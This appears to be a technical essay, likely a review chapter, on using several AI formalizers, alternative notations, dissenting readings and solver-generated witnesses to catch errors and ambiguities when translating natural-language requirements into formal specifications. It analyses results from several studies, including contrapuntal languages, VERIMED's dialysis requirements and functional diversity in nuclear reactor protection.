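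The first version of the paper, which Bayless and colleagues published in November 2025, gives even less support for requiring agreement. With one translation, 22 of 354 approvals were wrong (6.2%). When all three translations agreed, 13 of 176 were wrong (7.4%). Both this rise and the fall in the later version could be due to chance. These tests show that requiring agreement makes the system approve less often, but they are weak evidence that translations are more likely to be right when they agree.

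This is easy to miss because the paper's main measure is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. That share rose from 98.4% to 99.4%, but it would also rise if the system simply approved fewer answers. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the share of correct answers that the system approved.

An and colleagues do not analyse the ten surviving errors one by one, but the system's design suggests a cause. All three models translate into the same formal policy. In this test, an AI model had written that policy and nobody had reviewed it. If the policy misstates the original, three perfect translations of an answer will all lead to the same wrong verdict. Some translation errors probably survive too, because ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits, which An and colleagues name as sources of trouble, could mislead all three models.

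Results from LINC, another system in the same test, are weak evidence that the shared policy matters. LINC has one model translate the policy together with each answer several times, then takes a vote on the verdicts. It approved 75 correct answers and only one wrong one. However, it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases, and the rest may have been easier.

In a separate case study, a person spent several hours correcting the formal version of an airline's refund policy. Wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The numbers are small, and the reviewer had used some of the tests while making corrections. Still, the review improved both results, whereas requiring agreement improved one and worsened the other.

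One kind of error in the airline's formal policy resembles the mistake about invoices. The written policy opens with the rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists exceptions elsewhere, such as for passengers who were denied boarding. The AI model formalized the opening rule without the exceptions. The reviewer also found questions that the text leaves open. For example, passengers may get a refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether those who took the delayed flight qualify. In the first version of the paper, Bayless and colleagues write that only people with authority over a policy can settle its intended meaning.

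## Making the separate formalizations less alike

Two copies of one AI model can formalize a requirement separately and still arrive at the same reading that its author did not intend, as happened with the arbiter and the gift card. To make this less common, a project can vary the formalizers or their instructions. Models from different families share somewhat fewer errors than copies of one model, but rewording the prompt hardly helps. Researchers have also tried using different formal languages and assigning a formalizer a reading to adopt. Nuclear engineers go further and give two protection systems different requirements.

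### Why translating a formula back is a weak check

The easiest way to get a second formalization is to derive it from the first. Amrollahi and colleagues do this by translating a rule into a formula, the formula into English, and the English back into a formula.

An error in the first formula carries over into its English translation. Suppose a formalizer adds up the seconds in the valve requirement. The formula might be translated as "whenever the pressure has been above the limit for three seconds in total, the valve is open". This is clearer than the original sentence, so the model will probably formalize it correctly and the check will pass, even if the author meant three unbroken seconds. Two writers who both read the original sentence might at least have interpreted it differently.

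Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that both formulas can have the same wrong meaning, and they call passing the check necessary but not sufficient. Passing isn't strictly necessary, because a correct formula fails the check if a later step goes wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 formalized Texas traffic rules and a check failed, it also judged which step was at fault. It blamed the first formalization in 25% of its diagnoses, the translation into English in 21%, and the second formalization in 55%. If those diagnoses are right, most of the failures came from errors in the translation or the second formalization, which existed only for the check.

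Passing is still some evidence that a formula is faithful. A separate language model compared the English translations with the original rules and found that the translation contradicted the original or was unrelated to it for 16% of the rules that passed and 28% of those that failed. This measure is unreliable on legal text, but the difference appeared for both models and both sets of laws. A pass is more doubtful evidence when formulas are repaired until they pass. Repairs raised Claude's pass rate on the traffic rules from 45% to 85%, but they stop when the formulas agree, whether or not the formulas are faithful.

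Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, also warn that a round trip is not always a reliable test of the first translation. Their check compares the returned English with the original sentence, clause by clause and in both directions. If a model makes this comparison, however, it may misread the original in the same way as the model that formalized it.

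### Two languages for one requirement

Dai and colleagues keep the text and the model but change the notation. Their main example is the list task on which eight of thirty samples shared one error and only five were correct. Let D(r) mean that the number at position r is smaller than its predecessor, and L(r) that no later position has this property. The program should return the position where both hold, or −1 if there is none. The common wrong formula was

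r = −1 ∨ (D(r) ∧ L(r)),

which allows the answer −1 for every list. The correct one allows −1 only if no position satisfies D. Counting positions from 0, the answer for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 is 1. A program that stops searching one position too early returns −1, and the wrong formula accepts it.

The wrong formula already contains most of what the correct one needs. Dai and colleagues use such pieces to build two new languages for each task:

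1. The model writes ten formalizations in ordinary logic, called seeds.
2. A program cuts each seed into fragments and turns each fragment into a construct, a building block with gaps for other blocks. It makes two different sets of cuts, which produce two languages.
3. The model formalizes the original task ten times in each language.
4. A solver compares the results, and the method accepts any formalization that has an equivalent in the other language.

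Both languages must be able to express every seed, but no seed may have the same structure in both. For example, one language might express the formula "if the pressure is high, the valve is open" as a tree of two blocks, "when the pressure is high, …" and "the valve is open". The other might use three blocks, one for "if … then …", one for the pressure and one for the valve. Renaming the blocks cannot turn one tree into the other. If the second language also had the construct "if …, the valve is open", it could also express the formula in two blocks, and the languages would be too similar. The program looks for such overlaps and changes the cuts when it finds one. Dai and colleagues call the resulting pair contrapuntal languages, after musical counterpoint, in which separate melodies fit together.

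The aim is for errors that are common in one language to be rare in the other. In the earlier example, the tempting misreading had probability 0.6, the correct meaning 0.3 and each of ten other errors 0.01, so only 20% of agreements were right. Suppose that in a second language the correct meaning still has probability 0.3, but the misreading falls to 0.01 and one of the rare errors rises to 0.6. Two formalizers, one working in each language, would agree on the correct meaning 9% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time. As a result, 87% of their agreements would be right, although neither formalizer had become more accurate.

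This is an instance of the rearrangement inequality, under which multiplying two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding the results gives the largest total when both lists are in the same order. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, used it to prove that a related method improves on voting. The proof assumes that changing the task rearranges the errors, which only an experiment can test.

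### What the two languages achieved

Dai and colleagues tested contrapuntal languages on 161 tasks from HumanEval+ and 175 harder ones from LiveCodeBench, using GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter with and without its reasoning mode. Neither set of tasks has reference formalizations, so they counted a formalization as correct if it accepted the outputs of a reference program and rejected every buggy variant they tried. Some formalizations counted as correct may therefore contain errors that the tests missed.

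The table averages the results over the three model settings. The correct shares give every task with an accepted formalization equal weight.

| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted formalization | HumanEval+: accepted formalizations that are correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted formalization | LiveCodeBench: accepted formalizations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 30 | 73% | 33% | 49% | 20% |
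| Round trip | 65% | 37% | 52% | 18% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 30% | 51% | 9% | 47% |

Without any check, 23% of formalizations were correct on HumanEval+ and 9% on LiveCodeBench. So the round trip helped, but on the harder tasks it helped no more than a simple vote.

About half of the formalizations that passed in two languages were still wrong. The gain also comes with a large loss of coverage, some of it unavoidable because the seeds included a correct formalization for only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks. As a rough estimate from the averages, a vote on a hundred HumanEval+ tasks would accept a correct formalization for about 24 and a wrong one for 49, while the two languages would accept about 15 of each. The method therefore removes around two thirds of the wrong acceptances and more than a third of the correct ones. This is a good trade if accepting a wrong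 formalization leads to a false proof and rejecting one only leads to a question.

The headline gains of 12.0% and 42.9% over the strongest alternative are relative, and are calculated with every accepted formalization weighted equally. On LiveCodeBench, much of the gain came from GPT-5.4 mini, whose correct share rose from 26% to 50%. The correct share for Qwen in reasoning mode rose only from 58% to 64%.

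Dai and colleagues also measured directly whether the errors became less alike. When two formalizations in ordinary logic were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench. With one formalization from each contrapuntal language, the figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. This is far less separation than in the worked example, where it was nearly complete. Some of the improvement in the table probably comes from declining difficult tasks, which a vote doesn't do because it accepts the largest group, however small.

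The structure of the languages seems to matter. In another test, the researchers split the seeds in half and built one language from each half, without requiring different structures. The correct share fell by 15% when they weighted all accepted formalizations equally, and by 34.5% when they weighted tasks equally. On the list task, one of these languages produced no correct formalizations, while the common error appeared in both languages and passed. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of structure, because splitting the seeds may also have left a language unable to express some of them.

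The acceptance rule is also lenient. Ten formalizations in each language make a hundred pairs, and one matching pair is enough for acceptance. If an error has an independent 10% chance of appearing in each formalization, it will appear at least once in both languages 42% of the time, compared with 1% if there were only one formalization in each language. A project that copies the idea could reasonably require more than one match.

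Most of the wrong acceptances that Dai and colleagues examined came from tasks where no seed was correct. Both languages consist of pieces of the same seeds, so if every seed leaves something out, neither language is likely to lead the model to add it. The method also uses about 1.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a vote, which is a smaller drawback.

Using two existing languages would avoid the shared seeds, but the languages may not be able to express the same things. *SWE-Proof* (2026) compares specifications of the same software fixes in four languages. For a one-line fix, the version in EARS, a structured form of English, required that clearing a record's key not trigger another query. None of the three formal versions included this requirement. Such a difference may reflect the limits of a language rather than a different understanding of the requirement.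 Languages can also have the same limits. In one set of tasks, all three formal languages failed to distinguish the fix from the bug on exactly the same 22.

### The empty word

HumanEval task 154 shows that notation can affect how a model interprets a requirement. The task is to decide whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. For example, the rotations of "abc" are "bca" and "cab". The description doesn't specify the answer when the word to look for is empty.

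Qwen produced 22 valid formalizations in ordinary logic. Thirteen had the same meaning and required the answer "true" for an empty word, as the reference program does. Two others agreed with each other and required "false", and the remaining seven all had different meanings. A vote would have chosen "true" without anyone noticing that the answer for an empty word was in question. However, eight of ten formalizations in one contrapuntal language required "false", and all ten in the other required "true", so the answer would have seemed nearly certain from either language alone.

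The way a formula refers to positions may explain this, even if neither writer thought about empty words. If the formula requires the rotation to start at some position in the word, the answer for an empty word is "false", because it has no positions. If the formula first checks whether the word itself occurs, the answer is "true", because by the usual convention an empty word occurs in every word.

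Dai and colleagues found this case while checking results by hand. Their acceptance rule could have missed it, because one "true" formalization among the two remaining in the first language might have matched the ten in the second. Comparing the most common meaning in each language would have caught it. Such cases suit the method best, since the answer depends on how someone writes the formula. The literal reading of "shift the priority by one position" probably arises before the writer chooses any constructs, so a new notation is less likely to change it.

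### Changing the task instead of the notation

In their earlier paper on code, Dai and colleagues asked the model to solve a different problem whose answer could be checked against the answer to the original. If the original task is to write a program that prints data in some format, the altered task might be to write one that reads the format back. Running the first program and then the second should return the original data. Printing and reading need different algorithms, so a mistake in one program is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in the other.

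One test problem asked the solver to replace the question marks in a string with letters so that the string contained a second string as a subsequence. GPT-4o solved it 7% of the time and made its most common error 23% of the time, but the method still selected a correct program. Across two benchmarks, the method raised the probability that a selected program was correct by 16% compared with checks based on tests or formalizations.

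The paper also shows why a formalization can be a poor check on a program generated by the same model. One task required choosing at least as many black balls as white ones. A program always chose equal numbers, and a separately generated formalization repeated that calculation, so it accepted the program's answers.

Applying this to requirements is harder, as Dai and colleagues note in the later paper, because it needs a way of transforming specifications. One option is to have one formalizer describe the behaviours a requirement allows and another describe the behaviours it forbids. The two results should be exact opposites. But the second formalizer could write the usual formula and put "not" in front of it, which would preserve any errors in it.

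### A formalizer told to disagree

A more direct way to break agreement on a misreading is to tell a formalizer to use a different reading. Shashank added this step after the protocol issued its three false certificates for the gift card. A third formalizer, isolated from the first two, had to interpret the ambiguous phrase the way neither of them had, by not counting the bonus towards the cap. Its version differed from theirs on exactly the two requirements that depended on the bonus. Both requirements then went to the author, and the protocol no longer issued the three false certificates.

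Shashank then ran the step on all ten programming tasks, which took 20 more formalizers and cost $25. Under the original rule, a requirement went to the author whenever the new version differed from either earlier version in the context of the other requirements. This rule withheld 12 of the 87 correct certificates. Some of the new formalizers had made extra assumptions, so their versions differed on nearly every requirement, including many unrelated to the ambiguous phrase.

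A revised rule withholds a certificate only if the new formalization might reject some behaviour that an existing one accepts. If the new formalization accepts everything that the original two accept, any program that satisfies the originals also satisfies the new one, so the author's answer cannot change the verdict. In the gift card example, the original two accept a program that refuses the $495.01 load, but the new one rejects it, so the author's answer could change the verdict. The revised rule withheld only three correct certificates and still removed the three false ones. The final version of the rule, which Shashank built into the software, has the same totals but also checks behaviours outside the context of the other requirements, because reviewers showed that ignoring them was unsafe.

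These results are better evidence of the step's drawbacks than of its benefits. All three false certificates came from one phrase in one prompt, and Shashank designed the step after seeing them. The other nine tasks had no false certificates to remove. The revised rule also came after the results.

The step also works only where someone has already flagged a phrase as ambiguous and listed its possible meanings. For eight requirements in the programming tasks, both formalizers accepted some behaviour that the reference reading forbids. An added formalizer could reject such behaviour for only five of them.

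Research on database questions suggests that listing the possible meanings is itself difficult. In *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) used questions such as "return the rating of each hotel", where "rating" could mean a star rating or a guest score. When they asked a small language model to list every meaning, it gave all the valid ones for 26% of the questions in one collection and 17% in another. When they asked it to correct its own list, these figures fell to 14% and 6%.

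Saparina and Lapata then trained a second model to read the question and the first list and supply whatever was missing. Coverage rose to 53% on the first collection, which resembled the training data, but only to 19% on the other. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), they trained models to list the meanings and answers together, penalizing them for inventing extra meanings for clear questions. This also improved coverage. Larger models will probably find more meanings, but a formalizer told to disagree can't adopt a reading that nobody has considered, such as that the valve requirement refers to average pressure.

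### Different sources

All the methods so far give both formalizers the same text. If that text says 100 bar where its author meant 10, changing the language will not help, and a dissenting formalizer will have no ambiguous phrase to reinterpret. The intended value can only come from a second source.

Two analysts could interview different experts and write separate requirements. For a dialysis machine, each might ask a different nurse when the blood pump should stop. If one analyst writes down the wrong limit, the other probably won't make the same mistake, and a comparison will expose it. But the nurses may also give different limits because one works with children and the other with adults. A witness would then show a real difference between two correct requirements, and someone would have to decide which one applies to the machine.

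Separate sources can still share a mistake. Two nurses may have learned from the same manual, or two analysts may have spoken to the same head of department. In terms of Littlewood and Miller's model, the benefit of using separate sources depends on whether one tends to be right where the other is wrong. The extra work is easier to predict. Each source needs its own interviews and review, and every later change to the system means updating both documents.

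The early N-version experiments with several specifications did not test this properly, since one person wrote all three specifications in Kelly and Avizienis's study. Bishop was doubtful about routinely using several specifications, partly because they might not be equivalent. He expected projects to use one good method unless someone could prove mathematically that the specifications were equivalent. A solver can now often prove this when the specifications are formal and share a vocabulary. If the proof fails, the solver gives a case where the specifications differ, which is useful to a project looking for mistakes.

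Nuclear engineers go further with functional diversity, in which separate systems protect against the same danger in different ways. Bishop describes CANDU reactors, a Canadian design in which two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. There is no voting between the systems, so either can trigger a shutdown alone. A patent, *Nuclear Reactor Protection Systems and Methods*, describes circuits that detect the same event from different measured quantities.

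The pressure vessel shows how this protects against a wrong requirement. Suppose it is sealed and holds gas at 8 bar and 20°C, so that heating it to about 93°C raises the pressure to 10 bar. One system opens a valve at 10 bar and another at 90°C. If someone types 100 bar instead of 10 in the pressure requirement, the temperature system still opens the valve in time. But if a pump slowly overfills the vessel without heating it, only the pressure system can respond.

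The two requirements are therefore supposed to differ, so an equivalence check between them would always fail. Engineers could instead use a physical model of the vessel to check that each system keeps the pressure below the bursting point in the situations it is meant to handle. Both checks would use the same model and the same figure for the bursting point, so an error in the model or that figure could affect both systems. There are fewer shared assumptions than before, and whoever checks them can concentrate on physics instead of the wording of a sentence.

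EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, cautions that diversity adds complexity and is of limited value against errors in requirements. The caution makes sense for different programs written to one set of requirements. Separate protection systems avoid the problem because they can have different requirements. Bishop favours ordinary software diversity where separate systems are not an option and the requirements are well established, as in railway signalling.

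Deciding how much diversity is enough is still a matter of judgment. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) describes how to search a design for weaknesses that could make several parts fail together. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, later developed strategies for dealing with such weaknesses, drawing on documented experience, expert knowledge and best practice from nuclear power and other industries. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, reports that countries use different criteria for backup protection systems and have not agreed on how much diversity is adequate.

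A software project can borrow part of this approach by requiring a design to satisfy both sets of requirements, whether or not they are equivalent. This works well for prohibitions, because the design will avoid everything that either set prohibits as dangerous. It works less well when a system has to choose between acceptable actions. Bishop gives the example of a railway junction where either of two trains could safely go first. If one document requires the eastbound train to wait for the westbound one and the other requires the reverse, a system that obeys both will never let either train through.

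## Using disagreements to find ambiguity, and what that costs

Varying the formalizers, their languages or their sources produces more disagreements, and someone has to resolve them. A disagreement might be due to a typing error, or it might reveal an ambiguity in the requirement's text, which is worth finding even if nobody goes on to prove anything.

### From a witness to a correction

The dialysis specification sets an air-detection limit of 0.2 mL when the flow past a sensor is "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min", and 0.3 mL when it is between 200 and 400. Formalizations of these requirements disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min. A project can ask the requirement's author whether the limit at that flow is 0.2 or 0.3 mL. If the answer is 0.2, the project records it, changes the second range to "more than 200", corrects the formulas and repeats the check.

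The question has to cover both requirements together. If both ranges include 200, the limit at that flow must be both 0.2 and 0.3 mL, and if neither does, there is no limit at that flow. A consistency check that only looks for one state satisfying every requirement would miss the contradiction, because a state with any other flow can satisfy them both.

A witness shows what two formalizations disagree about, but not why. Suppose the pressure in the vessel stays high, the valve opens after three seconds and closes a second later, and only one formalization allows this. If one formalizer took "shall open" to mean a single movement and the other a lasting state, the author should reword the sentence. If both thought the valve should stay open and one left out an operator, the text can stay as it is. If the author never considered what happens after the valve opens, the specification needs another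 requirement. The solver returns the same trace in all three cases. Showing the trace to the formalizers may help, since someone who made a slip will probably say the formula is wrong, while someone with a different reading will defend it.

Many disagreements have little to do with defects in the text. On Shashank's hardware designs, they outnumbered the planted defects by more than three to one.

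Missing cases are especially hard to find because, as *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) points out, they have no keyword to search for. Even after finding one, an engineer has to decide whether the text omits it, which requires a new rule, or covers it too loosely, which requires a narrower rule.

One answer from the author can settle the results for several programs. In Shashank's online-order task, if the author says that free shipping from $50 takes priority over the rule that adding an item never lowers the total, the protocol certifies Claude Sonnet's program on all eight remaining requirements and reports that the Haiku and Opus programs violate the shipping rule. The same answer applies to any later program for the same request.

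The corrected formula still has to respect the answer. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, describe a system that questions users about unclear requirements and then translates them into a temporal logic for continuous signals. In their main example, a signal x₂ has to decrease "for the next 30 seconds" if another signal, x₁, exceeds 0.2 at some time between 10 and 150 seconds. The system asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user replies that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

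F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5),

where the brackets give time ranges in seconds. This formula starts the 30 seconds at time zero, before x₁ could have triggered the rule, so it ignores the user's answer. Testing the new formula on the case that the user had just settled would have exposed the mistake.

The answer to a single case also settles little about other cases. An author who says that the valve may not close after four seconds has not said whether it may close after ten. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes a way to ask broader questions about programs. Each question covers a family of inputs and offers several behaviours, and every candidate program fits exactly one of them. For the valve, the question might be whether it must stay open while the pressure is high. The method assumes that one of the candidates is what the user wants. That assumption fails if the formalizers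 share a misreading, so a project should probably add the option "none of these".

### Rewriting the text until a model agrees with itself

VERIMED, the system Hall and Eiers describe in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, uses disagreement to look for ambiguity. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalize each of the 64 dialysis requirements five times, with a setting that makes its output more varied. If any two formalizations of a requirement were not equivalent, the system treated the requirement as ambiguous. It then gave the model the witnesses and one formula for each distinct meaning, and told it to change the requirement's wording as little as possible until repeated formalizations agreed.

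The system flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (19%). After up to five rounds of rewriting, it flagged none, but some of the rewritten requirements don't mean the same thing as the originals.

| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A pump doses anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume" | "at exactly the set rate" | Dosing by volume has disappeared |
| Once the dialyzer is confirmed empty, the blood pump "cannot be started anymore" | It "cannot be started or kept running anymore" | A pump that is already running now has to stop |
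| The air limit is 0.2 mL for flows of 0 to 200 and 0.3 mL for 200 to 400 | Exactly 200 belongs to the lower range | The stricter limit applies at 200 |
| Both connectors "are connected to the patient simultaneously" | One is connected if and only if the other is | Having neither connected clearly satisfies the requirement |

Some of these changes may be improvements, but with each one the model made a decision about a medical device. The full system shows the final wording to a user for review, but Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether formalizations were faithful to the intent. The fall from 12 to zero therefore shows only that the model's formalizations came to agree with one another.

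The counts also suggest that some of the original disagreement was not about meaning. The results list 14 distinct meanings for the anticoagulant requirement, although five formalizations can express at most five. They report that only 44% of all pairs agreed before rewriting, but with five formalizations per requirement, the 52 unanimous requirements alone would have brought that figure to 81%.

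A possible explanation is that the prompt let the model write several logical statements for one requirement, and the program compared them separately. A requirement with two consequences, such as entering bypass mode and disconnecting the dialyzer, would then look ambiguous whenever the model wrote a statement for each. The rewritten requirement adds that "neither consequence is optional or independent of the other", which would make sense as a way to get the model to write a single statement.

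### When all the samples agree

VERIMED treats a requirement as having a single formalization if all five samples agree. This is a weak test for ambiguity. If a model produces a second reading 5% of the time, five samples will miss it 77% of the time, and 59 samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model never produces that reading, no number of samples will reveal it, even if half of human readers would choose it. In the empty-word case, the text left a question open, but all ten formalizations that Dai and colleagues generated in one language resolved it the same way.

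The logic can also hide different readings of a requirement. VERIMED's formulas describe one state of the machine at a time, so they can't express "for three seconds without a break" or "stays open". None of the three questions about the valve could have caused a disagreement unless the vocabulary already contained variables for timing.

Experiments suggest that programs written from the same ambiguous text often agree. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, rewrote programming tasks to make them ambiguous. For one set of 164 tasks, people checked that every rewritten version had at least two plausible meanings that would lead to different behaviour. Five models, released between 2023 and late 2024, each wrote five programs for every version. Depending on the model, only 17% to 39% of pairs of programs from the same model gave different test results. The tests may have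 missed some real differences, but most pairs evidently behaved the same way.

Disagreement was also an unreliable sign of ambiguity, because 6% to 24% of pairs differed even on the original, clear tasks. With Claude 3.5, 21% of pairs differed on ambiguous tasks and 17% on clear ones, so a disagreement was very weak evidence that a task was ambiguous.

In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), Richter and Papadakis tested the assumption that a model's samples diverge when a requirement is underspecified, and found that models settle on one interpretation instead. Clarifying questions based on differences between samples could miss the detail that mattered. After one round of such questions, the models settled on an interpretation that failed hidden tests in 37% to 77% of cases, more often than before. An answer about the wrong detail may make a model more consistent without bringing it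 closer to the intended meaning.

Having a model rephrase the requirement before each attempt doesn't solve this. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) explains that a model has to interpret a question to rephrase it, so the new wording tends to contain only the interpretation the model chose. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests how well coding agents ask for clarification, reports a similar problem in single-turn tasks, where the most common failure was to assume the most likely meaning without saying so, for instance by taking "clean up" to mean deleting rows with missing values.

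Rewriting a requirement can make a shared misreading permanent. Suppose a model reads the valve requirement as three unbroken seconds 80% of the time and as three seconds in total 20% of the time, and the author meant the total. Five samples will disagree about two thirds of the time, so the system will probably detect the ambiguity. If the model then changes the text to "three consecutive seconds", all later samples will agree on the wrong reading, and so will anyone who reads the new text, including people who might have understood the original correctly. Asking the author about the four-sample witness before rewriting would avoid this.

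Examples from the requirement's author offer some protection. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a similar loop that rewrites a programming task until the model's programs all behave alike and reproduce any input-output examples in the task. If an example shows the valve opening after three separate seconds of high pressure, a rewrite that requires consecutive seconds will fail. If the task has no examples, agreement is the loop's only goal.

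### How many questions the author gets

On Shashank's hardware designs, which were correct, one formalizer's reading of a specification left 8 to 27 decisions for a person to make. A formalizer had about 13 requirements per design on average, so this is roughly one decision per requirement. Shashank did not measure how long people took, but at five minutes each, 27 decisions would take more than two hours for a specification of less than a hundred lines.

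The automated version of the protocol also produces many questions. Given the gift-card prompt and a program by Opus, it certified seven requirements and produced 24 questions. For a program that reads durations such as "2h", it certified five requirements and listed 13 open items after about 45 minutes of computation. At least two of those items were useful. One showed that the program crashed on "002h", and another showed that the request contradicted itself by allowing "99h" while limiting durations to one day.

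Too many questions can make people ignore the important ones, and holding a release until questions are answered can delay correct work. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) tested AI agents that checked software written by other agents. Checkers that worked from the specification before looking at the program raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. All the final programs were correct, but a release rule based on the checkers' unreviewed evidence would have blocked up to 14 of 15.

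Even so, the checkers sometimes missed points that the researchers had deliberately left open. One was whether to ignore capitalization beyond basic English characters. Checkers that started from the specification raised this in three or four runs out of five, depending on the setup. No checker in any setup asked whether there should be an administrator role.

Other systems ask far fewer questions. The system in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* generates five candidate formulas and asks the user about a concrete case only if the best candidate that passes tests of the code competes with a good one that fails them. Across 416 tasks, this gave the user a correct formula to choose in only nine cases. The researchers used the reference formula to simulate the user's answers, and the system ended with a correct formula in all nine cases with one model and in seven with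 another. The second model generated no correct candidate for 78 of the tasks, so choosing between its candidates could not have produced a correct formula for those. A model wrote the sentences to be formalized by describing existing formulas, which probably made them clearer than ordinary requirements.

### Asking the model directly

Telling a model to ask about anything unclear is another way to look for ambiguity, and it takes much less work than the full protocol. Shashank compared the two methods on 20 short programming problems from a public collection. Each problem had an original version and three deliberately defective ones, which were ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, making 80 requests in total. Neither method had any code to examine. The protocol finished reviewing 72 of the 80 requests, and the table counts those on which it asked a question backed by a solver's result.

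| Method | Defective requests questioned | Original requests questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 34 of 53 (64%) | 3 of 19 (16%) |
| Same model, told to ask before coding | about 56 of 60 (93%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |

Asking directly found more of the defects than the protocol did and raised fewer false alarms. The protocol could not finish seven of the defective requests, and if those count as misses, the share of defects it found falls to 57%. Shashank accepts that the protocol finds no more defects than asking directly does on requests this short.

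It makes sense that comparison does worse, because two formalizers reveal an ambiguity only if they choose different readings. A model asked about ambiguity may recognise that another reading is possible even if it always chooses the same one. The gap may also be larger because the collection is public. A model that remembered the original problems could notice that a request had changed, but two formalizers might both fall back on the version they remembered.

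Direct questioning looks much less reliable in other experiments. When Yang and colleagues asked models whether a task was ambiguous, only about half of the tasks the models flagged were. Each ambiguous task had a clear counterpart, so the models were flagging clear and ambiguous text about equally often. Fang and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet missed 44% to 51% of the ambiguous requirements in their main test, while computer science students with brief training missed 28%. These models are older than Shashank's, and the tasks were different, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement is. A project should test its own model on both clear and defective requirements before relying on the model's questions.

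Fang and colleagues detect ambiguity with a trained classifier instead of disagreement. It missed only 7% to 9% of ambiguous requirements, but it was trained on examples that GPT-4o made ambiguous on purpose, so it may do worse on natural ones. Their system generates several formulas only after the classifier flags a requirement. It then translates the formulas back into English and uses the differences to word a clarifying question. This seems a better use of disagreement, but it still depends on at least one formula reflecting a different reading.

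People then have to answer the questions, and they don't always agree. In Fang and colleagues' study, three specialists answered the questions about each defective requirement, and the formulas from two specialists' answers matched 87% of the time. None of the specialists had written the requirements, so they were guessing at someone else's intent. A project that sends questions to whoever is available, instead of to the author, will have the same problem.

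### What the concrete case adds

A witness is most useful once someone suspects a problem, because it shows that two readings lead to different behaviour. In Shashank's test, 33 of the protocol's 34 questions about defective requests concerned the planted defect, and 27 included a concrete function call. *ClarEval*, by contrast, describes agents that detected a problem but only asked questions such as "Can you provide more details?", which give the author little information.

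Concrete cases also help models correct their answers. Hall and Eiers had Claude answer 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and a solver checked each answer against the formalized requirements. Claude could revise a rejected answer up to five times. It reached 80% accuracy when the feedback listed the violated requirements, and 98.5% when the feedback also included a counterexample. Accuracy here means agreement with the formalized requirements, so this result doesn't show whether those requirements match the intent.

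A solver can also find problems that a model doesn't report. When Shashank asked Opus about the ten programming tasks without giving it any tools, 81 of its 90 replies named the planted conflict. None named the conflict in a loyalty scheme where a customer's points set their tier but the tier could never go down. If each task had nine replies, Opus missed only this conflict and missed it every time, so asking again would not have helped. The solver found it in two seconds and gave an example of four calls. It was searching for contradictions within one formalization, which doesn't require a second formalizer.

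These strengths suggest asking for possible readings first and comparing formalizations afterwards. A model can list the possible readings of a requirement in a single reply. Saparina and Lapata note that the model then sees the readings it has already given, which encourages it to look for different ones, while separate samples may all repeat the same one. Formalizers can write a formula for each reading, and a solver can discard any formula equivalent to another and produce a witness for the rest. The requirement's author then gets questions only about differences that affect the system. Comparing separately written formalizations is still worthwhile, mainly to catch slips and the occasional reading missing from the list.
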